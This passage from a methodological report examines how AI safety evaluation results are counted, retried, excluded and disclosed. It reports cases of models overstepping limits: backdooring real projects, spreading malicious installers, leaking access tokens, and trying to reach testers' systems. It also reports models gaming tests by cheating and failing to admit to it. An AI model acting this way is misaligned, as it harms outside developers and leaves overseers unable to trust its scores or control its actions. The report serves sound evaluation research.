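A false finding can recur as consistently as a correct one. In one project, all 25 scans reported that an attacker could insert database commands (SQL injection), but the function only prints the text and never sends it to a database. In another project, all 25 scans reported the same type of flaw, which Snyk's scanner had missed, and Tal and colleagues think the models were probably right. Extra findings, meaning those not in the reference set, are therefore not necessarily false. These two reports probably account for ten of the 22 extra findings that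 appeared in every scan, because each counts once for each configuration. The reference set comes from a product that Snyk sells, so the results measure agreement with that product and how stable the reports are, not whether they are accurate.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The count for a safety incident depends on whether the unit is the action or the run. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a July 2026 exercise with seven models and two simulated networks, and counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

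The ratio of 17 to 2 doesn't account for how often each model was tested. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that the figures are counts, not rates. AISI's account gives the number of runs for each model, so the rates can be calculated.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other five models | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 | 122 |
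| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Actions per 100 runs | 40 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Share of runs affected | 21% | 3% | 0% | 8% |

Someone who wants to know how often such a test goes out of bounds needs the 8% figure. The figure of 16 actions per 100 runs could mislead that reader into thinking that twice as many runs went wrong. It is more useful to a security team that has to investigate and clean up after each action.

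Deciding what counts as one action also takes judgement. In one run, an agent trying to get malicious code into a real project produced three successive versions of it and sent five file transfers to the project's maintainers. In another, the agent put the same malicious installer into 145 repositories (online folders of code). AISI must have grouped many such steps together to reach its total of 19. If it had counted each repository separately, the total would have been well over 100, with nearly all of it from one run, even though the agents had done exactly the same things.

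AISI says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and clustered into a few connected behaviours. One agent's sustained activity accounted for many of the cases, but at most nine if each case belongs to one run, because eight other Mythos 5 runs had at least one each. Other behaviours recurred in separate runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four Mythos 5 runs and the GPT-5.6 Sol run used public tunnelling services to make attack tools on the test machine reachable from the internet. The engineers who design the next test can treat this behaviour as one problem to fix, even though it appears in half of the affected runs.

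The number of distinct behaviours also depends on how the investigators separate one from another. AISI highlights four as the most significant, but three were largely part of the same campaign to get code into one project.

The runs were not independent either. One Mythos 5 agent deliberately published an access token for its GitHub account. The Hacker News reports that agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, found and used the token. If all three are among the ten affected runs, the ten contain at most seven independent cases. AISI's later simulations should avoid this problem, because agents that never reach the real internet can't leave anything there for one another.

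If the runs had been independent, the gap between 9 of 43 and 1 of 35 would be fairly strong evidence that the models differ, since it would have a probability of about 2% if both were equally prone to such actions. The shared token weakens that evidence, particularly because the only affected GPT-5.6 Sol run used it. AISI doesn't present the figures as a comparison, and its technical report doesn't establish that both models faced matching conditions. AISI also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. If one model got more of those runs than the other, its rate would be higher for that reason alone.

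The absence of unsanctioned action by the other five models is even weaker evidence. They had 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that takes unsanctioned action in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, would take none in nine independent runs about 12% of the time.

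## Runs that crash, are excluded or are run again

Some runs give testers no usable result because the software crashed, the provider blocked a request or the model cheated. Testers can count such a run as a failure or a success, exclude it or repeat it. In one evaluation from June 2026, this choice changed the main result by a factor of more than 20.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a person would need. The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR fits a curve to the model's success rates across task lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

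METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating runs | In the numerator (successes) | In the denominator (runs) | Time horizon | 95% interval |
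|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | No | Yes | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | No | No | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | Yes | Yes | over 270 hours | not given |

The time horizon can change far more than the success rates used to calculate it. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks without cheating. In 20 runs of 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in nine, fails honestly in five and cheats in six. Its success rate on the long tasks is 9/20 (45%) if cheating counts as failure, 9/14 (64%) if the testers discard those runs, and 15/20 (75%) if cheating counts as success. On a logistic curve, each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. If the testers fit such a curve to the one-hour and 16-hour rates, the time horizon, where the curve crosses 50%, is about 13, 44 or 256 hours, respectively. The last two figures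 extrapolate far beyond the longest task.

Each rule makes a different assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would never have solved the task, which is too pessimistic if it took a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success assumes it would always have solved the task. Discarding the runs assumes it would have solved the task as often as in its honest runs of the same task, which is too optimistic if it mostly cheats when stuck.

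Discarding cheating runs also leaves nothing from which to calculate a success rate when the model cheats in every run of a task. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks this way, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3 hours depends on how well METR detects cheating, since a cheating run that it missed would count as a success under all three rules.

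METR therefore considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. A low score in a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer, so METR's standard rule is not the cautious choice there, even though it may sound strict.

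### Cheating in AISI's tests

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI counts as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal. In the cyber tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for answers. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates from 475 runs of each model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

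These are rates of detected attempts to cheat, successful or not. A language model searched the transcripts for cheating, and because it may have missed some, AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for its published capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

Differences of this size can make one of two equally capable models score higher only because it cheated more. Suppose GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview each solved half of their runs honestly, and cheated at the rates above in other runs. If the testers count cheating as failure, both models score 50%. If they discard the cheating runs, GPT-5.4 scores 58% and Claude Mythos Preview scores 54%. If they count cheating as success, the scores are 64% and 58%.

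Testers can't avoid the problem by asking models which of their runs to exclude. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating, described it as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

Whether a run is valid also depends on what it is used to measure. AISI accidentally misconfigured one task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A score of zero on that task would not reflect the model's ability, so a capability score should exclude it. But a count of cheating should include the attempt, because it is evidence of how the model behaves when a task is impossible.

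### One missing run out of 12, and one out of 500

AISI's Zero Energy test, reported in December 2026, has a much smaller gap in its data. A model has to take control of the research section of a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth.

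GPT-6 Astra's success rate is 11/12 (92%) if the twelfth run would have failed and 12/12 (100%) if it would have succeeded. These worst-case bounds require no assumption about why the run stopped, but they account only for the missing run, not for chance variation in so few runs. The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is 72% for 11 successes in 11 runs and 62% for 11 in 12.

The same calculation gives narrower bounds for a large sample. The early AISI results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra include 60 failures in 499 runs. If AISI planned 500 runs, the rate for all 500 is between 60/500 and 61/500, or 12.0% and 12.2%. The gap between the bounds equals the share of planned runs that are missing, which is one in 12 for Zero Energy and one in 500 here.

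Missing runs matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a test finds two failures in 450 completed runs and another 50 runs have no result. The failure rate across all 500 runs could be as low as 0.4%, if none of the missing runs failed, or as high as 10.4%, if all of them did, which would add 25 times as many failures as the testers saw.

Random infrastructure faults can affect models unequally because longer runs are more likely to be interrupted. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If faults occurred at random once every 500 hours on average, they would interrupt about 8% of 42.6-hour runs and 3% of 15.4-hour runs. Within one model's results, runs that are going badly may also last longer and so be interrupted more often.

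Zero Energy had another fault that AISI couldn't fix by excluding a run. A misconfigured router gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. AISI kept the results but described the runs as starting from "assumed compromise", a position that an attacker would normally have to reach first. The success rates are valid for that starting position, but they don't show how often the models would get in from outside.

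### Why retrying can change the rate

Rerunning crashed runs gives testers a full set of results, but a new run may not resemble the one it replaces. Suppose a model truly fails a safety test in 10% of runs. Half of the failing runs crash before testers can score them, perhaps because misbehaviour takes more steps and uses up the machine's memory. Only 5% of safe runs crash. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 failing runs and 45 safe ones are lost.

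| How the testers treat the 95 crashes | Failures | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 50 | 905 | 5.5% |
| Retry each until it completes | about 55 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Count them as safe | 50 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Count them as failures | 145 | 1,000 | 14.5% |

Retrying gives the same 5.5% as leaving the crashes out, because failing runs are just as likely to crash the second time. But it makes the results look complete, so a reader can't tell that anything is missing. The true rate of 10% lies between the worst-case bounds in the last two rows.

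The size of the bias follows from the crash rates. Let a be the share of failing runs that crash and b the share of safe runs that crash. Then

reported odds of failure = true odds × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and the multiplier is 0.5/0.95, which gives a reported rate of 5.5%. With retries, the reported rate is correct on average only when a equals b, meaning that crashes are unrelated to the outcome. If the crash rates were swapped, so that half of the safe runs crashed, the reported rate would be too high, at about 17%.

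Retrying crashed runs can correct for crash rates that differ between scenarios, but not for a link between crashing and failing within a scenario. Suppose a model fails one scenario 50% of the time and another 2%, for an average of 26%. Half of the runs of the first scenario crash, regardless of outcome, and none of the second do. Excluding the crashed runs would leave the first scenario with half as many results as the second and lower the pooled rate to 18%. Retrying them would restore the equal numbers and the 26%.

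Interruptions at random moments can create such a link through output length. The DeepSeek-V4 paper warns that regenerating interrupted replies from scratch favours short ones, because long replies are more likely to be interrupted. Grabowski measured this effect in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper*. He had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100,000 pieces of literature, choosing the form of each, such as a haiku or a chapter of a novel. He then simulated random interruptions that stopped 10% of the requests, and retried each interrupted request until it finished.

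The interruptions would stop about 7% of haikus and 31% of chapters. After the retries, the average piece was 19% shorter, and the number of chapters fell from 11,499 to 8,919. The model did not change, and every request eventually produced a complete piece.

A safety test of an AI agent could have the same problem. If an attack takes ten hours, a safe run takes one hour, and random interruptions come every 20 hours on average, testers would lose 39% of attacks and 5% of safe runs. Retrying the interrupted runs from the beginning would turn a true attack rate of 10% into a reported rate of 6.6%. Grabowski notes that DeepSeek's developers avoid the bias by resuming interrupted replies where they stopped.

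### Timeouts, blocks and refusals

Other runs end early because the model reaches a limit or a safeguard stops it. Whether a run ends this way often depends on what the model was doing.

According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, when a run reaches a time or token limit, AISI's Inspect software scores whatever the model has produced by then instead of treating the run as an error. The result is nearly always scored as incorrect. That lowers the score in a test of ability, but in a test for harmful acts it can make the model look safer, as the turn limit may have done for GPT-6 Astra. An ordinary time limit also counts time spent waiting for a busy provider, so the same limit can leave one model less time to work than another. Inspect's separate limit on working time excludes most of this waiting.

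Providers can also block a request before the model answers it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request and return a normal response, marked as a refusal and labelled with the policy area. These blocks depend on the content of the request, so excluding them does not remove requests at random. Suppose a model without safeguards would comply with 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a classifier blocks 90 of those and ten others. The product gives ten harmful replies in 1,000, or 1%. A tester who excludes the blocked requests as errors gets ten in 900, or 1.1%. If the tester reports 1.1% as the model's failure rate without safeguards, the figure is about nine times too low, because that rate is 10%.

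Anthropic explains how developers can send a refused request to another Claude model, which will usually answer it. That is useful in a product, but in a test it would mix two models' answers into the rate reported for one model.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a refusal can look like a lack of skill. By default, Inspect scores a refused task like any other, typically as zero, and AISI warns that this is indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Suppose a model solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks, tries and fails on 35, and refuses 30. Its score is 35% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the testers leave them out. If it could have solved every task it refused, its true ability is 65%. Testers can make refusals visible by setting Inspect to treat them as errors. If they also exclude errors from the score, the result in this example rises from 35% to 50%.

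### What Inspect does with errors

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error and, as AISI's *inspect eval-retry* states, doesn't retry the failed run. Even with automatic retries off, a tester can then use a command that keeps the completed runs and repeats only the failed ones. The command writes a new log file without overwriting the old one, so testers who keep both can still see which runs failed the first time.

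Testers can also set Inspect to retry each failed run automatically, up to a chosen number of times. AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this risks "distribution shift". In its example, only certain kinds of input trigger a bug, so those inputs get more attempts than others and possibly a higher chance of success. AISI advises testers to check afterwards that the results of retried runs don't differ significantly from the rest.

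This check can reveal some problems, but it would miss the bias in the 10% example. There, 5.5% of the runs that complete the first time are failures, and so are 5.5% of those that complete after a retry, because crashes remove failures from both groups in the same way. To find the missing failures, testers have to look at the crashed attempts. The Inspect framework records the errors that led to each retry, which at least shows how many attempts crashed and why.

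Another setting makes Inspect score a crashed run on what the model did before the error. It applies only to the last attempt, so a tester who wants to score the original crashes has to turn automatic retries off. In a safety test, this setting would count misbehavior that happened before the crash. It would still count a run as safe if the model had been about to misbehave, so the resulting rate of misbehavior is still likely to be too low.

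Testers can also allow a share of errors, such as 10%, before the evaluation counts as failed. Inspect leaves the failed runs unscored by default. With a 10% limit, an evaluation that finishes normally could be missing a tenth of its results, which makes the worst-case bounds up to 10 percentage points wide.

Some runs never finish, no matter how often testers retry them. AISI describes agent tests in which a few runs hang, someone stops the program, and the same runs hang again on retry. Testers can end the loop by recording these runs as final errors, but they then have no results for exactly the runs that behaved unusually.

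### Rules fixed in advance

Deciding which runs to exclude after seeing the results can bias the rate, just as choosing between duplicate runs can. Suppose the simulator malfunctions in 10% of 1,000 runs, regardless of what the model does, and the model fails in 100 runs. If the testers check every run for malfunctions, they remove about ten failures and 90 safe runs, and the rate is 90/900, still 10%. But testers often check failures most closely, because those are the results they will have to defend. If they check only the failures, they remove the same ten but keep the 90 faulty safe runs, and the rate falls to 90/990, or 9.1%, even though each exclusion was justified.

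A rule written before the test can prevent this. It should state which faults make a run invalid, how many retries each run gets and how to count a run that still has no result. Where possible, the person applying the rule should see the machine's error records but not the model's score. The same rule should apply to every model in a comparison, although it can still favour one model if that model's failing runs crash more often.

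A rule set in advance can still rest on a false assumption. METR would have reported only a figure of 11.3 hours if it had simply followed its standard rule for cheating. It also published the results under the other two rules, which showed how much the figure depended on the choice of rule. For most tests, two sets of results are enough, one with every planned run and one after exclusions. If they agree, readers don't need to decide which rule is better.

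When the worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful, testers can calculate how many of the missing runs would have to be failures to change a decision. In the crash example, 95 of 1,000 runs crashed and 50 of the other 905 failed, an observed rate of 5.5%. Suppose the developer has promised to stay below 8%. The total would reach that limit of 80 failures if 30 of the 95 crashed runs, or 32%, would have failed. A developer might dismiss this as unlikely because it is nearly six times the rate in the completed runs, but in this example the real share is 53%.

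Testers can check by repairing the fault and resuming a random sample of the crashed runs from where they stopped. Of 20 such runs, about 10 or 11 would be failures. If the testers applied that share to all 95 crashes, their estimate would rise to about 10%, the true rate.

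## What to disclose when comparing models' failure rates

Readers can check few of these choices unless evaluators report them. Several official bodies published advice on reporting in 2026, but most of it concerns tests of what models can do, and little of it covers oversampling, retries or duplicates.

### What current guidance covers

The main American document is AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks that the standards institute NIST released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March, and other institutes were still citing the draft in July. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of the draft's practices. The draft treats the number of runs per test item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and it names the randomness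 in a model's answers and the choice of items as two sources of chance variation. It also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, which would allow paired comparisons. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report the variation between runs of the same task, because a model that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails different tasks each time.

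A second NIST report from 2026, AI 800-3, concerns the interval method. It distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to test a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. NIST reports that in many cases this approach measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

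The most detailed international document is *Best Practice* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed this first document in July 2026, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan further guidance, particularly on agents.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to run each item several times, report uncertainty and state how they combine repeated runs. It also asks them to keep full logs, label each run as a debugging, development or final run, and document any faults and what they did about them. Such records would be enough to answer most questions about retries, but NAAIMES doesn't list which counts to publish. It also gives no rule for weighting oversampled groups or merging duplicates.

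NAAIMES also has a narrow scope. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. Two of these exclusions apply to AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra because it measures an agent's behaviour, although NAAIMES says many of its practices also suit agent tests.

One of those practices would leave AISI with much less data for its final result. NAAIMES tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another, and calls mixing the two one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests keeping 20 to 30% of the items for the final result, as a rule of thumb to start from. AISI apparently improved its simulation using some of the same scenarios that it later reported on. Keeping only 20 to 30 of its 100 scenarios for the final result would have avoided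 this. But if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, five runs of each would be equivalent to only 45 to 68 independent runs, compared with about 227 for all 100. Writing a few dozen extra scenarios for the early tests would be a better solution here.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote the network's advice on disclosure, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and Canada's industry ministry, ISED, published it. The advice has a wider scope than the NAAIMES document and covers jailbreak tests. ISED asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the model's settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They should also say whether a rate is for a single try or for a user who asks in hundreds of different ways. ISED doesn't mention retries, exclusions or duplicates by name, though a full account of the method would include them.

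ISED also proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations, and warns that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This caution is useful, but overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ. In the earlier example with 24 and 14 failures on the same 200 scenarios, the separate Wilson intervals overlap, at 8–17% and 4–11%, yet the paired test gave a p-value of only about 0.02. Evaluators should therefore report an interval for the difference as well as one for each model.

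### Ten items to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to compare two failure rates.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Target population | A rate on difficult prompts can be hundreds of times the rate in ordinary use |
| How testers chose the scenarios, and on which model's results | Scenarios chosen from one model's failures make that model look worse than others |
| Runs per group of scenarios and per model | Readers need these to notice oversampling and calculate precision |
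| Pooled and weighted rates, with the weights | The pooled rate changes with the division of runs even if the model doesn't |
| Attempts allowed and stopping rule | More attempts make at least one failure likelier, and early stopping can bias an average |
| Runs planned, started, excluded and retried | Missing runs determine the worst-case bounds, and retries can hide them |
| Deduplication rule, with counts before and after | Merging copies can reverse a ranking |
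| Grader's error rates on this population | False alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare |
| Interval method, and what it treats as independent | Intervals that ignore repeated runs of a scenario are usually too narrow |
| Changes made after seeing results | Choosing a rule by its effect on the result biases the rate |

Evaluators should report these in addition to the model's version and settings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, show how much settings can matter. They ran the jailbreak method GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small differences in set-up, such as the template that formats a conversation. The success rate was 47% without a system message (the standing instructions that precede a user's request) and ranged from 71% to 85% among set-ups with one.

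Beyer and colleagues cite jailbreak papers that used only 40 to 159 prompts, and write that many papers explain poorly or not at all how they chose their prompts. Anyone who wants a fair comparison then has to rerun the older methods on a new selection, which can take a lot of compute. The jailbreak method GCG, at its default settings, takes 256,000 forward passes (single calculations of the model's output) per prompt.

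### The items in AISI's Astra report

This table applies the ten items to AISI's September 2026 report. "Inferable" means that a reader can work the item out from other details.

| Item | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Stated | Difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts failed and internet access seems to be on by accident |
| Choice of scenarios | Stated | A language model wrote 100, and AISI selected ten using Astra's early results |
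| Runs per group and model | Inferable | Five per scenario, but GPT-5.5's number of scenarios is missing |
| Pooled and weighted rates | Inferable | With equal runs per scenario, the pooled rate weights scenarios equally |
| Attempts and stopping rule | Stated | Up to 200 turns per run, but the number of resets is missing |
| Planned, started, excluded and retried runs | Missing | One comparison has 50 runs on one side and 49 on the other, without an explanation |
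| Deduplication | Missing | AISI calls the scenarios diverse but gives no similarity check |
| Grader error | Missing | Researchers checked the judges against human review but give no error rates |
| Interval method | Missing | The text gives percentages without intervals |
| Changes after seeing results | Stated | AISI improved the simulation after early tests and defined the attack stages after the runs |

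As the last row shows, Souly and colleagues classified the stages of an attack "post-hoc by manual analysis", which affects the meaning of the 29%. This probably didn't distort the comparison much, because attempted delivery of harmful code is a natural place to draw the line, but defining the stages before the runs would have removed the doubt.

Grader error could matter more. If the judges caught every real attack but wrongly flagged 5% of the other runs, Astra's true rate would be about 25% instead of 29%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's would be about 1% instead of 6%. Such a high false-alarm rate is unlikely, because AISI later found no attempted deliveries in 500 runs of GPT-5.5, where judges with that rate would have flagged about 25. This evidence is indirect, because runs in which a model never comes close to an attack are easier to judge.

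AISI could fill several of the gaps by publishing one file that lists each model's failures and completed runs for each of the 100 scenarios. Readers could then see whether the 29% covers 100 scenarios or 90 and where runs are missing. They could also calculate clustered standard errors and make a paired comparison of the models. AISI appears to have the necessary records, because its appendix labels an example "s1_005::e0", which looks like a code for one scenario and one run.

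### A summary for a news report

A news report has no room for ten items, but two sentences can cover the ones most likely to mislead:

The UK AI Security Institute designed simulated hacking exercises to provoke rule-breaking. In these exercises, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra tried to plant malicious code in outside software in about 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure how often either model would do this in ordinary use. In the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early tests, adding one sentence about the limits of the exercise cut its rate from 52% to 8%.

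A shorter version could omit the ten scenarios, but if it gave the 8% without the 52%, readers would think the added sentence had cut the rate from 29% to 8%. It should also describe the instructions accurately. Help Net Security wrote in its headline about the test that Astra attacked "despite being told not to". That fits the runs with the added sentence better than the runs behind the 29%, whose instructions didn't mention the public internet.

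### Recomputing a rate from counts

If evaluators publish the number of failures and runs for each group of scenarios, readers can calculate the weighted rate themselves. In this invented example, the pressure scenarios make up 10% of the target population.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure scenarios | 100 of 250 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Other scenarios | 5 of 250 (2%) | 18 of 450 (4%) |
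| Pooled rate | 105 of 500 (21%) | 48 of 500 (9.6%) |
| Weighted rate | 5.8% | 9.6% |

With the worked design's weights of 0.1 and 0.9, model A's weighted rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. A's pooled rate is more than twice B's, although A fails less often in both groups. Model A still has the lower weighted rate if readers replace the 10% share with any other, as long as they use the same share for both models.

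The counts also give a 95% interval for the difference. If the runs are independent, the gap of 3.8 points has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from 1.1 to 6.5. But group totals don't show how the failures are spread over scenarios. If each model's runs covered ten pressure scenarios and 90 others, with a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the interval would be −0.3 to 7.9, so the models might be equally safe. Readers need counts for each scenario to tell which interval is more accurate.

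### What evalci can and can't do

Given results for each run, software can do most of the remaining calculations. The evalci library takes a table whose rows list the item, model and score, with optional columns for the group and repeat number. It can also read results directly from two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. A single command produces the gap between two models with its interval, a p-value and the number of items. Other commands correct for multiple comparisons, resample whole scenarios to allow for clustering, or calculate how many items a test needs. Chandrahas checked the routines against independent software or exact calculations, so using the library is safer than writing the formulas from scratch.

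The library can't check whether the table describes a fair test. From model A's 500 runs above, it would calculate an interval around 21%, with no warning that half of the runs came from a tenth of the population. Chandrahas describes no function for weighting groups, so an analyst would have to get each group's rate separately and combine them. Software also can't recover runs that testers deleted before making the table. Testers can avoid this by keeping a row for every planned run, with a column for the reason if it has no score.

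If a model never fails, the library's clustered interval has a width of zero, as does the simple formula's. The library's Wilson and exact intervals avoid this but assume independent runs. GPT-5.5 had no failures in 500 runs, five for each of 100 scenarios. The 3/n upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% if the runs were independent and 3% if all five runs of a scenario always agreed. An evaluator who can't estimate the correlation between runs of the same scenario should report both bounds.

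### What disclosure costs

If developers train on published test prompts, even by accident, a new model may refuse those requests but still comply with similar ones. ISED therefore recommends holding back part of a test set, probably a large part, and comparing results on the published and unpublished prompts. The hidden part has to be big enough to show a difference. If a model fails on 20% of the hidden prompts and, because of training, on only 5% of the published ones, detecting that gap with 80% power takes about 75 independent prompts in each part. With ten hidden prompts and 90 published ones, the power would be only about 20%.

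Scale AI withholds the data for DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. It developed the test with the NIST centre that wrote the AI 800-2 draft. The centre has recently been renamed, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a wider NIST programme in which outsiders submit datasets and NIST tests models on them without releasing the data for training. The programme starts with models that process images as well as text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help much with misbehaviour rates.

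Some scenarios are dangerous to publish. A full set of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and questions about weapons may contain the information that a model should withhold. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer that has to fix the problem. The public version can explain how testers made and checked the prompts, and include invented examples. AISI went further in its Astra report and printed five starting situations drawn at random from the main runs. Random examples give a fairer picture of a test than the most striking ones, which are useful mainly for showing what a model can do.

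Publishing failure counts without the prompts avoids most of these risks. A file that lists scenario 37 as failing in four of five runs helps neither an attacker nor a developer who wants to train on the test. But readers can't see whether scenarios 37 and 38 are near-copies. Evaluators can give every scenario a group number, with near-copies sharing the same number, and state the similarity threshold they used. Readers could then merge the copies or cluster the standard errors without seeing the prompts, though they would have to trust the grouping.

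Developers may also want to keep the weights private, because the weights show how often customers make each kind of request. A developer could publish a range instead of an exact figure. If pressure scenarios make up between 5% and 15% of use in the example above, model A's rate is between 3.9% and 7.7%, and model B's is between 6.8% and 12.4%. The ranges overlap, but model A has the lower rate at any given share. An outside evaluator with access to the private data could confirm the range. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the NIST centre and the nonprofit OpenMined are developing ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

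The last drawback is length, since system cards already report dozens of tests and ten extra lines for each would make them harder to read. ISED proposes layers of disclosure, with more detail for riskier systems, and warns that overly rigid templates could encourage developers to game them. For most tests, the main text could give the rate, its population and an interval, with the ten items in an appendix and the counts in a file. If there is room for only one addition, it should be the counts of failures, completed runs and planned runs for each scenario and model, from which readers can calculate the group totals, rates, intervals and worst-case bounds.
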